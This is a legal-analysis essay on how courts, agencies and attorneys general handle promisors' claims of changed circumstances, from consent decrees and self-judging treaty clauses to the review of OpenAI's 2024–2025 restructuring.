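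In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower courts had used the wrong standard when they refused to modify a consent decree, and it sent the case back. Under the standard the Court set, the party seeking a change must first show a significant change in facts or law. A change in facts may be enough if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, or if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable. A party that anticipated the change when it signed will ordinarily fail unless it can show that it agreed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply.

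At the second step, any modification must address the problem that the change created and go no further. The U.S. Supreme Court warned against rewriting a decree so that it required only the constitutional minimum. A sheriff who had promised more than the Constitution required could not use overcrowding to cancel everything above that minimum. Within those limits, judges should defer to local administrators on how to solve the problem.

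In 2009 the Court applied the rule to a dispute over schools in Nogales, Arizona. A trial court had found in 2000 that the state's funding for pupils learning English was arbitrary and broke federal law. The state missed several deadlines and incurred more than $20 million in contempt fines, later cancelled on appeal, before the legislature passed a funding law in 2006. The state's school superintendent and legislative leaders then asked for release. They argued that Nogales was now meeting its federal duty by other means, including a new teaching method and better management.

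The lower courts refused to lift the order because the special funding was still inadequate. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this approach was too narrow. The party seeking release still had to prove that circumstances had changed, but the lower courts should have considered whether the state had achieved the order's purpose in some other way. If the state had put a "durable remedy" in place, continuing to enforce the order would be improper.

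Promisors often say that they have replaced an old commitment with something better, and *Horne* gives them a way to make that argument. But the Court sent the case back for findings on four alleged changes rather than accept Arizona's account of them, and the order stayed in force in the meantime.

The Court had special reasons to be flexible. Long-running orders can tie elected officials to their predecessors' choices and take decisions about public money away from voters. These reasons do not apply to a private company that regrets its own promise. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, reported that lower courts disagreed about how far the flexible standard applied outside the reform of public institutions. Before *Rufo*, many courts had required proof of a "grievous wrong", which is much harder to show.

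### Petitions to reopen an FTC order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, has its own procedure for releasing companies from its orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests to reopen* (2024), a company must make a "satisfactory showing" that changed conditions of law or fact, or the public interest, require changing the order. RSR, a lead smelting company that the FTC had ordered to sell most of what it gained in a merger, filed such a petition, arguing that changes in its industry had made the sale unnecessary.

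The company must support its request with specific facts sworn to by someone competent to testify, not just a lawyer's letter, and must file all its material at the start. The FTC (2000) says that credible and reliable evidence must support the showing. The request normally stays open for public comment for 30 days, and the commission must decide within 120 days of filing. A promisor therefore knows the longest that prior approval should take, which it cannot know in most courts.

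The FTC is independent of the company, but it is reviewing its own order, and it can reopen that order without finding that anything outside the agency has changed. In January 2025 it finalized a consent order that barred Exxon from appointing the oil executive Scott Sheffield to Exxon's board. Two months later Sheffield asked the FTC to set the order aside, according to the agency's *Order Denying Petition to Reopen*. The FTC, by then under a new administration, denied his petition because he lacked standing. It then set the order aside on its own initiative, with Exxon's consent, because it had come to think the original complaint was deficient.

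The same happened to the FTC's 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that, according to the FTC's complaint, had let subscribers generate false product reviews. The FTC reviewed the order in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan and concluded that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. Rytr consented, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

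Neither decision resolved a changed-circumstances claim on the merits. The agency had reassessed its own complaint, and in Rytr's case its policy on AI had also changed. Once the company and the agency agreed, neither had a reason to argue for the people the order protected, and in that situation prior approval protects people only to the extent that the reviewer is willing to refuse it.

An FTC rule that took effect in January 1996 ends certain provisions of orders automatically, generally after twenty years, without a petition. The fixed end date avoids a dispute about whether conditions have changed enough to justify ending them.

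### Charitable restrictions and the small-fund exception

A donor who gives a college money for scholarships in one subject restricts how the college may use it. Most American states handle changes to such restrictions under versions of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2006. If the donor does not agree to a change, the college generally has to apply to a court. To change the purpose, it must show that the restriction has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. It must also notify the attorney general, who has a right to be heard, and the new use must be consistent with the charitable purposes in the gift document.

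The model act makes an exception for small, old funds. If a fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than twenty years old, the institution may decide for itself that one of those four conditions has arisen. It must notify the attorney general, wait 60 days, and use the money in a way consistent with the donor's stated purposes. It does not need approval, so if the attorney general does nothing, the change goes ahead. States can choose their own figures, and some have set a higher dollar limit.

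For example, an $18,000 fund set up in 1985 to pay for a typing prize would produce $720 a year at a 4 percent return. A court petition costing $5,000 would use up almost seven years of that income, so requiring one to protect the donor's restriction would do the donor little good.

This is self-certification, but the legislature has left the institution little room to abuse it. Anyone can check the fund's age and value. The institution judges only whether the restriction still works, and a wrong judgment would affect the use of less than $25,000. An official who can go to court hears about the change before it happens.

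Contract law lets a promisor act alone with far more at stake. Fresenius did not have to wait 60 days, and the value of the deal was not capped. But Akorn knew at once that its buyer was leaving, could afford to sue the same month, and wanted something a court could order or value in money. Self-certification is tolerable in those conditions because a court can still overturn it. The case for prior approval is stronger when the beneficiaries are prisoners, schoolchildren or hospital patients, who may not be able to sue in time or may lose something that money cannot replace.

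### One dispute under both timings

Suppose a chemical company persuades a town to accept a storage depot by promising to keep an emergency crew there day and night for ten years. The crew costs $200,000 a month. In the fourth year, the company says new automatic sensors have made the crew unnecessary. The town disagrees, and a court needs six months to decide.

Under an ordinary contract, the company can send the crew home at once and save $1.2 million before the judgment, but under a consent decree it has to keep paying until the court releases it.

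| | The company is right about the sensors | The company is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later review | The company saves $1.2 million and the town loses no protection | The town has no crew for six months, and the company owes damages |
| Prior approval | The company spends $1.2 million unnecessarily | The town keeps its crew |

Delay helps whichever side has what it wants while the case is running, which is the company under later review and the town under prior approval. A 120-day limit like the FTC's would cut the company's cost of waiting to about $800,000. If the company were already close to bankruptcy, even that might bankrupt it, and the crew would then be gone too.

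Damages are a poor remedy here. If no leak occurs during the six months, the town will struggle to prove a loss, and the company may keep most of what it saved by breaking its promise. If a leak kills people, damages cannot bring them back, and the company may not have enough money to pay.

Prior approval can be the better rule even when the promisor is probably right. If the company has a 70 percent chance of being right, prior approval wastes an average of $840,000 (70 percent of $1.2 million). If the company is wrong, six months without the crew might add a 1-in-200 chance of an accident costing $1 billion, an expected loss of $5 million. With a 30 percent chance that the company is wrong, later review has an expected cost of $1.5 million, so prior approval is cheaper. If the added risk is only 1 in 1,000, that cost falls to $300,000 and later review is cheaper. The calculation is no more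 reliable than these guesses, and the company would supply most of the data behind them.

The town could ask the court for a preliminary injunction, an order to keep the crew in place until the judgment. This would work almost like prior approval, except that the burden of proof would shift to the town. The town would usually have to show that it was likely to win and that it faced harm that damages could not repair, perhaps before it had seen the sensor data. It might also have to post a bond to cover the company's costs if the order turned out to be wrong. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the town could easily be denied the injunction, even though on the figures above it would be worth keeping the crew.

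Settling the timing when the parties make the promise is safer. The town could insist on a clause that requires the crew to keep working until a named reviewer has ruled. Petaluma's health district had a right of consent in its contract, but Providence suspended the birthing center anyway. The town would therefore also want the contract to set what the company owes for each day it stops work before the ruling.

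## Self-certification: clauses that let the promisor decide

A promisor with bargaining power can use a self-judging clause, which makes its own judgment the test of whether an exception applies. These clauses usually contain a phrase such as "if it considers" or "as determined by". A beneficiary with bargaining power can instead insist that the contract name an outside reviewer.

Suppose a bus company promises a town that it will run a night bus for ten years. The contract could deal with changed circumstances in several ways:

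| Term in the contract | What a court would ask if the bus stopped |
|---|---|
| No exception | Did the company have a general defense, such as impracticability? |
| "unless fewer than ten people a night use it" | How many people used it? |
| "on a route and timetable that the company may choose" | Is the company still running a night bus, and did it choose the timetable honestly? |
| "unless the company considers the service impracticable" | Did the company honestly think so? |

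Ordinary discretion, such as over the route and timetable, lets the company choose how to keep its promise, but a court can still rule that one bus a month isn't a night service. Under the self-judging clause in the last row, the company decides whether it has to keep the promise at all. If a contract has no exception, the company can still plead a general defense, but a court decides whether that defense succeeds.

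### Lauterpacht's argument

In the 1950s France sued Norway at the International Court of Justice on behalf of French holders of Norwegian bonds. The bondholders wanted payment in gold, but Norwegian legislation had suspended the gold clause. Both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, but France's acceptance excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction, as understood by the Government of the French Republic".

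The rule of reciprocity allowed Norway to use France's exclusion against France, and Norway did so as a fallback argument in *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957). The International Court of Justice declined jurisdiction on that ground alone. It did not examine whether the dispute really was a domestic matter, because Norway had said that it was.

Hersch Lauterpacht, who was by then a judge of the Court, agreed with the result but not with the reasoning. Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, argued that the French declaration was void. Part of his case was specific to the Court, whose Statute gives it the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. The rest of his case applies to promises generally:

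1. A court can enforce an instrument only if it creates a legal obligation.
2. A party that may decide whether its obligation exists, and how far it extends, has not taken on an obligation.
3. France had kept that power. It could use it after a dispute had already reached the Court, and the Court would have to accept its decision.
4. The exception could cover almost any dispute, so there was no remaining area in which France was clearly bound.
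5. Nobody could check whether France was using the power in good faith, because the clause took that question away from the Court too.
6. The Court could not strike out the offending words and keep the rest, because France had treated them as essential to its acceptance.

He concluded that the declaration was a statement of political purpose and not a legal undertaking.

The second premise is familiar from contract law. Someone who says "I will pay you if I decide to" has not promised anything. French law voids an obligation if it is subject to a condition that depends purely on the debtor's will, which lawyers call a potestative condition. Lauterpacht found the same principle in a leading American treatise on contracts.

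The fourth premise is easier to dispute. Lauterpacht pointed out that governments had described tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners as domestic matters. In 1955 Argentina had cited Britain's exclusion of domestic questions when it refused to take a dispute over Antarctic territory to the Court. So the French exception may well have been as wide as he said. But his argument applies only to exceptions wide enough to cover nearly all of a promise, and many self-judging clauses are narrower. If the bus company could stop the service only when it considered its drivers to be in physical danger, it would still have to run the bus when fuel became expensive.

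He also addressed the objection that most treaties bind states even though no court has jurisdiction over them, so it shouldn't matter that no court could review France's decision. He answered that an ordinary treaty fixes what each state must do, and neither has to accept the other's reading of it. Hungary could announce that the Danube treaty had ended, but Czechoslovakia was free to disagree. If the treaty had let Hungary end it whenever Hungary considered circumstances to have changed, Czechoslovakia would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

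### Good faith as a limit

The main reply to Lauterpacht is that a promisor must use a self-judging clause in good faith. The promisor must honestly hold the required opinion and can't use the clause for an unrelated purpose. On this view the promise still binds, although less tightly.

Norway took something like this position. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* points out that Norway did not claim the French clause gave a state an absolute right to shut out the Court. Norway accepted that a government could not use the clause in a case that manifestly had nothing to do with domestic matters.

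Lauterpacht had held the same view in a 1953 report for the International Law Commission, but by 1957 he had abandoned it. He now thought that a legal duty of good faith means something only if somebody impartial can find out whether the promisor has kept it. Governments that used these clauses had said that public opinion and their own reputation would restrain them, but had refused to let the Court judge whether the restraint had worked.

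He added that a court has to look closely at whether a claim is right before it can decide that the claim is too weak for anyone to make honestly. A light review for good faith can therefore turn into the full review that the clause was meant to prevent, and a court that wants to avoid this will probably accept any claim that sounds plausible.

However, Lauterpacht's conclusion depended on an unusual feature of the French clause. It concerned the Court's own jurisdiction, so a state that used it removed the Court's power to hear the case. The United States had a similar clause covering domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", and relied on it against Switzerland in *Interhandel*, the case in which Lauterpacht (1959) dissented. Most self-judging clauses instead create an exception to some other duty. If a court already has jurisdiction over that duty, it can at least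 ask whether the promisor acted in good faith.

### A file the judges never saw

The Court did so in a dispute over the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died in Djibouti. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for the file of the French investigation. A 1986 convention required the two countries to help each other in criminal cases, but either could refuse if it considered that helping was likely to damage its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The French investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused in February 2005. Four months later the French ambassador told Djibouti only that France was not in a position to comply.

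In the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), Djibouti described the exception as self-judging but argued that France still had to act reasonably and in good faith. The judges accepted that France had very wide discretion, limited by good faith. They asked whether the right French authority had made the decision and whether its reasons were of a kind the convention allowed. France passed on both points. Clément had written that the file contained intelligence documents and that handing it over would endanger French agents.

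The review went little further. Djibouti had suggested that France could remove or black out the sensitive pages, and the judges admitted that Clément's decision did not make clear why this was impossible. France explained only during the case that material from about 25 intelligence notes ran through the whole file. Because the judges had not seen the file, they could not have ordered France to send an edited version, according to the Court's summary, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008).

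A reviewer in that position can catch a promisor that gives no reason or an irrelevant one, but it will probably miss a promisor whose reason is suitable but untrue. So although the Court was independent and gave a reasoned judgment, it did not rule on whether sending the file would have harmed France.

France did lose on a separate point, because the convention required a state to give reasons for any refusal and France had given Djibouti none. The Court added that merely citing the exception would not have been enough. An explanation helps the refusing state show its good faith, and it may help the other state change its request to remove the obstacle. But the Court held that France could still rely on the exception, and Djibouti got no remedy beyond the finding that France had broken its duty to explain.

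*Declaration of Judge Keith* defines good faith more fully by quoting the Danube judgment, under which a state must apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be realized. The purpose of the treaty in this case was mutual assistance, so a reviewer using that test would have good reason to ask whether France could have sent part of the file.

### Russia's emergency

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has treated a self-judging clause differently, by dividing it into parts. In 2016 Russia restricted road and rail freight crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. It banned some goods and required the rest to enter through Belarus under seal. Ukraine complained to the WTO.

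Russia relied on the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of several categories, such as action taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that it alone could decide whether these conditions were met, so the panel hearing the case had no jurisdiction. The United States, which was not a party, also argued that the panel could not review the matter. The exception dates from 1947, but no panel had interpreted it before, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025).

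In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel noted that grammar alone did not settle how much of the exception the words "which it considers" covered. They could apply only to whether an action was necessary, or also to what a state's essential security interests were, or even to whether an emergency existed. The panel rejected the last reading because the exception's categories, such as an emergency, could not limit a state's discretion if the state also decided whether they applied. Letting the state decide every part of the exception would make trade obligations an "outright potestative condition", a French legal term that Lauterpacht had also used.

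The panel therefore decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. An ordinary political or economic quarrel does not qualify. The panel also said that a war or other such emergency involves "a fundamental change of circumstances", so it was ruling on something close to a changed-circumstances claim.

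Russia gave the panel little detail about the emergency. It said only that one had occurred in 2014, and asked a "hypothetical question" about a neighboring country with unrest near the border, refugees and a frontier it no longer controlled. When the panel asked how hypothetical this was, Russia pointed to a trade report in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in its east. Ukraine complained that Russia had not properly identified the emergency. The panel disagreed, and found other evidence of the emergency in a United Nations General Assembly resolution and in the sanctions other countries had imposed on Russia.

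Russia won the case, but Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019), a law firm's note, stresses that the ruling established that WTO panels may review such claims. The panel applied only a light test to Russia's choice of measures. Russia could largely define its own security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith and the restrictions were not implausible as protection for those interests.

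Pinchis-Paulsen and Crivelli criticize that test in *Separating the political from the economic*. They describe the panel's reasoning on plausibility as circular and argue on economic grounds for a stricter assessment of the restrictions. They also accept that the panel's findings fit the legal design of the exception.

### Who answers which question

The WTO panel had the reviewer decide whether circumstances had changed and left most of the decision about relief to the promisor. A contract can do the same by naming an event that outsiders can verify and letting the promisor choose its response. For example, the bus company might be free to cut the service as it thinks fit, but only after a court or an auditor has confirmed that passenger numbers fell below ten a night.

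The panel considered it irrelevant which state was responsible for the emergency, although Russia had annexed Crimea. The law of treaties is stricter on this point, as Hungary found in the Danube case. A self-judging clause lets a promisor judge its own claim, and it may also let the promisor rely on trouble that it created unless the drafters add a condition about cause.

Dividing the questions also works less well when the named event is vague. Outsiders can usually tell whether a war is going on, but they can't easily judge whether "competitive conditions" have made a promise unreasonable. A promisor that writes such a vague condition, for example into an AI safety framework's escape clause, keeps much of the power to decide even if a reviewer has to confirm that the condition is met.

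### The business judgment rule

Company law protects directors in a similar way. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the court leaves the decision alone, even if it turned out badly, as long as it had some rational business purpose.

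A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the decision, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without seeing the merger agreement or a proper study of the company's value. If most of the directors have a conflict of interest, they generally have to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

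Like the Djibouti judgment, the rule has courts examine who decided, how and why, but seldom whether the decision was right. However, shareholders who sue can often obtain board minutes, emails and testimony, so a Delaware court may know far more about a board's honesty than the International Court knew about Clément's file.

The rule protects directors against claims on behalf of the company or its shareholders. It does not let a company decide for itself whether it has broken a contract with somebody else, so a board can't make an ordinary contract self-judging by voting that conditions have changed. Strine did not defer to Tyson's board on whether IBP's business had collapsed, and Laster made his own finding about Akorn's.

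A public pledge is different because the people it was meant to serve usually have no contract to enforce. If a board abandons the pledge, shareholders may be the only people with standing to object, and the business judgment rule will normally protect the directors against them. The board's opinion can therefore be final even if the company never wrote a self-judging clause.

### What a self-certified claim is worth as evidence

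Suppose a promisor has the final authority to decide whether circumstances have changed, and it announces that they have. The invented figures below illustrate what determines how much an outsider should believe the announcement.

Suppose that conditions have changed enough to justify release from 300 of 1,000 promises. Promisors claim release in all 300 cases. They also claim it falsely in 80 percent of the other 700, or 560 cases, because release is valuable to them. They need not be lying, since they can convince themselves that release is justified. Of the 860 claims, 300 are true, or about 35 percent.

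So an outsider learns very little from the claim, because the promisors would probably have made it even if conditions had not changed. The outsider should put the chance of a real change at 30 percent before hearing the claim and at 35 percent afterwards, even though the promisors are honest whenever conditions really have changed.

Suppose a reviewer is right about 85 percent of both true and false claims. The reviewer accepts 255 of the 300 true claims and 84 of the 560 false ones, so about 75 percent of the accepted claims are true.

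Review may also discourage weak claims, since a promisor that expects to lose may want to avoid the expense and embarrassment. If review cuts false claims from 80 percent to 20 percent of the unchanged cases, promisors make only 140 false claims, and the reviewer accepts 21 of them.

| | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | 300 | 560 | 35% |
| Accepted by a reviewer | 255 | 84 | 75% |
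| Made when promisors fear rejection | 300 | 140 | 68% |
| Made when promisors fear rejection, and accepted | 255 | 21 | 92% |

Much of the improvement comes from promisors making fewer claims. In the third row, a claim is almost twice as believable as under self-certification, even though the reviewer has not yet decided anything.

The reviewer refuses 15 percent of valid claims, so 45 promisors stay bound when they should have been released, but wrongful releases fall from 560 to 21. Leaving aside the expense of the hearings, review is worthwhile on these figures unless a wrongful refusal does about twelve times as much harm as a wrongful release. That is possible, because refusing to release a charity from a promise that is bankrupting it could destroy the charity, while wrongly releasing a charity might only reduce a service.

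### If the assumptions are wrong

Reputation may restrain promisors even without a reviewer, as the governments in Lauterpacht's account said it would. If reputation alone cut false claims to 20 percent, 68 percent of self-certified claims would be true. With a reviewer, 92 percent of accepted claims would be true, a much smaller gain than in the original example.

Reputation works that well only if outsiders eventually find out that a claim was false and the promisor still needs their trust. A company that regularly borrows money meets both conditions better than one that makes a single promise to people it will never deal with again. Reputation also works better when a reviewer assesses the claim, because a reasoned rejection gives the public stronger grounds for distrust than suspicion alone.

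Outsiders may also be able to see the facts for themselves, as with the fall in uninsured patients at Mission Community Hospital. A reviewer adds little in such cases and is more useful when the promisor holds most of the evidence.

This creates a problem for the WTO's way of dividing the questions, because the panel relied most on the promisor's word where it was hardest to check. The panel itself examined whether there was an emergency between Russia and Ukraine, which was publicly visible, but largely left Russia to decide whether stopping trucks was necessary, which outsiders were much less able to judge. There are good reasons for this deference, since a state may have secret information and trade experts are not well placed to second-guess its defense policy.

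The example also assumes that the reviewer makes mistakes equally in both directions. Suppose instead that the promisor chooses the reviewer, who accepts 95 percent of true claims and 45 percent of false ones. If promisors make the original 560 false claims, only 53 percent of accepted claims are true. Promisors would soon learn that weak claims often succeed, so review would also deter few such claims.

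A reviewer can also be too strict, perhaps because the public will blame it for a bad release but will never hear about a bad refusal. If it accepts 65 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, 87 percent of accepted claims are true, but 105 of the 300 promisors with valid claims stay bound by their promises. The share of accepted claims that are true is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's quality on its own, and somebody also has to check the claims the reviewer refuses.

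### Checking some claims and charging for others

Reviewing every claim is expensive, and economists have studied cheaper ways of keeping promisors honest. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) models a contract in which one side knows how well its business has done and the other must pay for an audit to find out. If the first side could pay less by reporting a bad year, it would always report one. In the basic version of the model, the best contract therefore sets a fixed payment and allows a smaller one only after an audit. For promises, this means that nobody has to investigate a promisor that keeps performing, but a request for release should trigger a check.

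Townsend also found that auditing a random selection of reports can be cheaper than auditing all of them. Suppose a false release is worth $1 million to a promisor, and a reviewer with 85 percent accuracy examines a quarter of all claims. A promisor with a false claim then has about a 21 percent chance of being refused release. To make false claims unprofitable, the reviewer would have to add a fine of about $3.7 million to each refusal. But a promisor with a valid claim would have almost a 4 percent chance of being wrongly refused and fined. Townsend's model avoids this problem because its audits always reveal the truth.

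Another approach is to let the promisor decide but penalize it for release. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Susanne Lohmann, 1992) models a government that hands control of inflation to a strict central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In normal times, overruling is not worth the penalty. After a severe shock it would be worthwhile, so the banker gives way just enough to keep the government from overruling. The government therefore keeps its commitment through small shocks but not large ones, and no outsider has to judge how large a shock was.

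Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied a similar idea to trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments can't predict when industries at home will demand protection, so they are more willing to sign an agreement that lets them suspend their obligations temporarily. If they could do this without giving anything up, they would do it all the time. If they had to give up too much, they would break the agreement instead, or never join. An escape clause that requires a moderate sacrifice, such as compensating trading partners, avoids both problems.

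A promisor's willingness to pay is better evidence than its word alone, but it only shows how much the promisor wants to leave. Tyson might have paid a large sum to escape its deal with IBP even if its main reason was regret. The release fee also has to match what the promisor gains by leaving. At the chemical depot, the company saved $200,000 a month by sending the emergency crew home, so it would recover a $500,000 fee in two and a half months, whether or not the new sensors worked.

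## OpenAI's claim before two attorneys general and a federal court

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each go to court to defend OpenAI's charitable purpose, Delaware's because OpenAI is incorporated there and California's because OpenAI holds charitable assets and operates there. When OpenAI decided in 2024 that it needed a new structure, it had to convince both offices of that need, or at least persuade them not to sue.

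### The capital-needs claim

OpenAI made its fullest argument in a letter of 15 May 2025 to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Two outside lawyers signed it, in reply to a petition from OpenAI's critics. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the argument runs like this:

1. The founders knew in 2015 that they would need a lot of money, and they thought donors would provide it.
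2. Research by OpenAI and others then showed that progress depended on computing power. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much of it as GPT-1, released two years earlier.
3. Rivals with no charitable mission were outspending OpenAI. In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left, had raised more than $12 billion for his own company, xAI.
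4. Many investors declined to put money into OpenAI because its structure did not offer ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on a new structure in the near term.

OpenAI had already made the first part of this argument in 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could pay investors and staff a capped return. It now said the same pressures had grown. It warned that if it could not compete for capital, a few companies with no duty to the public might end up controlling artificial general intelligence.

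The evidence that something changed is strong. OpenAI's nonprofit received almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018, according to its critics' own figures. At that rate, it would have needed about 132 years to collect the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised from investors in October 2024.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that developing GPT-3 cost billions of dollars, but they cited no source, and the figure needs checking. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019 and did not invest again until 2021, after GPT-3 was out. The lawyers' letter also contains no sworn facts, and the FTC would not reopen one of its own orders without them.

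OpenAI's answer on coverage is less convincing, because rich commercial rivals were a large part of the reason for starting a nonprofit in 2015. Musk testified years later that the founders wanted a counterpoint to Google's profit-driven AI lab, DeepMind. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that seeking a profit would create "misaligned incentives". The founders apparently did not foresee how much their plan would cost. A reviewer would have to decide whether a far higher cost is a new circumstance or an ordinary risk of that plan.

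A reviewer would also have to decide what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI denied that it wanted release from its mission and described the nonprofit form as the means its founders had thought most effective. On that view, only the means had changed. But when OpenAI introduced itself in 2015, it told the public that its research would not need to generate a financial return. If donors and early staff relied on that statement, the nonprofit form was part of the promise.

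### The petitioners' case

OpenAI was answering a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. In *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 9 April, the coalition did not deny that OpenAI needed a great deal of money, but blamed the need largely on OpenAI's own choices, including its rapid growth and its determination to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion.

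They also pointed to the terms of the October 2024 funding round. OpenAI had two years to become a for-profit business, or the $6.6 billion would turn into debt. OpenAI seems partly responsible for this pressure, because it accepted terms that penalized it for keeping its structure and then cited them as a reason to change. But it may have had no better offer, and a reviewer could only find out by seeing what other investors had proposed.

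The petitioners argued that everything the nonprofit had built belonged to a charitable trust. In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, OpenAI had "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purposes. In 2019 it moved most of its staff, research and computing resources into the new subsidiary. The petitioners accepted that the move was technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary.

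The petitioners believed that the nonprofit's control failed in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, who had a financial interest in the business, pressed for his return. He was back within days, and the directors critical of him resigned. The petitioners concluded that the nonprofit could no longer protect its assets, and they wanted Bonta to have those assets valued and moved to independent charities.

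OpenAI replied that the employees had acted out of commitment to the mission, and that the board was larger and better governed after the episode. It said the nonprofit had received a stake worth the fair market value of what it transferred in 2019, according to an independent valuation. The petitioners complained that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer to Bonta's office. OpenAI said it had, citing an annual filing from November 2020, about twenty months after it announced the change.

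The two sides also disagreed about whether the mission had stayed the same. The 2015 certificate committed the nonprofit to seek, "when applicable", to open source its technology, meaning to release it for others to use and build on. OpenAI dropped that commitment in 2020. In Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, a nonprofit scholar later noted that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024. Both edits make it harder to measure the company against a fixed promise, though neither proves that OpenAI abandoned its purpose.

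Some of the petitioners were willing to concede that circumstances had changed and argue over the remedy. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, chief executive Fred Blackwell accepted that the nonprofit form might no longer suit OpenAI, but argued that OpenAI still owed the public the value of what it had built as a charity. More than fifty organizations had signed the petition.

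### How the request shrank

In December 2024 OpenAI asked for much more than it eventually got. It published a plan under which a public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would no longer control the company, but would hold shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

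In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Investors would still get ordinary shares.

Business Standard reports that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, still completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. Investors may well have insisted on ordinary shares, but at least one very large investor did not insist on ending nonprofit control. OpenAI therefore seems to have sought more relief in its December plan than its need for capital could justify. Nobody would have learned this if the attorneys general had accepted the company's first account of what investors required.

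### Delaware's statement of no objection

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Her office hired independent counsel and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

On 28 October 2025, Delaware Attorney General Jennings announced a statement of no objection to OpenAI's recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*). Such a statement means that the attorney general's office will not oppose a transaction, usually on conditions. Jennings described three concerns: that the safety mission should come before the company's financial interests, that the nonprofit should keep control, and that the nonprofit should be treated fairly, both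 in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

Jennings obtained commitments on all three. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, remains a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI also promised to give the nonprofit access to its research, models and staff.

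These are questions about the new structure. Jennings's announcement does not discuss whether computing costs had made the old structure unworkable, and it does not include Moelis's figures or conclusions.

### California's memorandum

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said that his office had conducted an even longer inquiry, investigating for a year and a half and negotiating extensively. This led to a signed memorandum of understanding between his office and OpenAI's nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Six of its 28 numbered paragraphs largely determine how valuable the review was and what can happen next.

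In paragraph 22, Bonta agreed not to object to the deal, relying on the information OpenAI had given him and on a list of promises and assurances from the company, including that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit in financial terms. He also required that OpenAI had not left out any material facts and that the nonprofit's board approve the deal. His last condition gave him a changed-circumstances clause of his own, since it required that there be no material change in OpenAI's business that would oblige the company to update its information.

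Under paragraph 28, the office relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and assurances. It stated that it knew of no facts to the contrary and reserved all its rights. This language protects the state, because a false assurance would undermine the agreement. It also means the office does not vouch in the memorandum for anything OpenAI told it.

Paragraph 19 governs certain future changes. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

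- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission in its charter
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The list does not cover OpenAI's safety framework. Another paragraph requires the company to give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but does not specify how many days.

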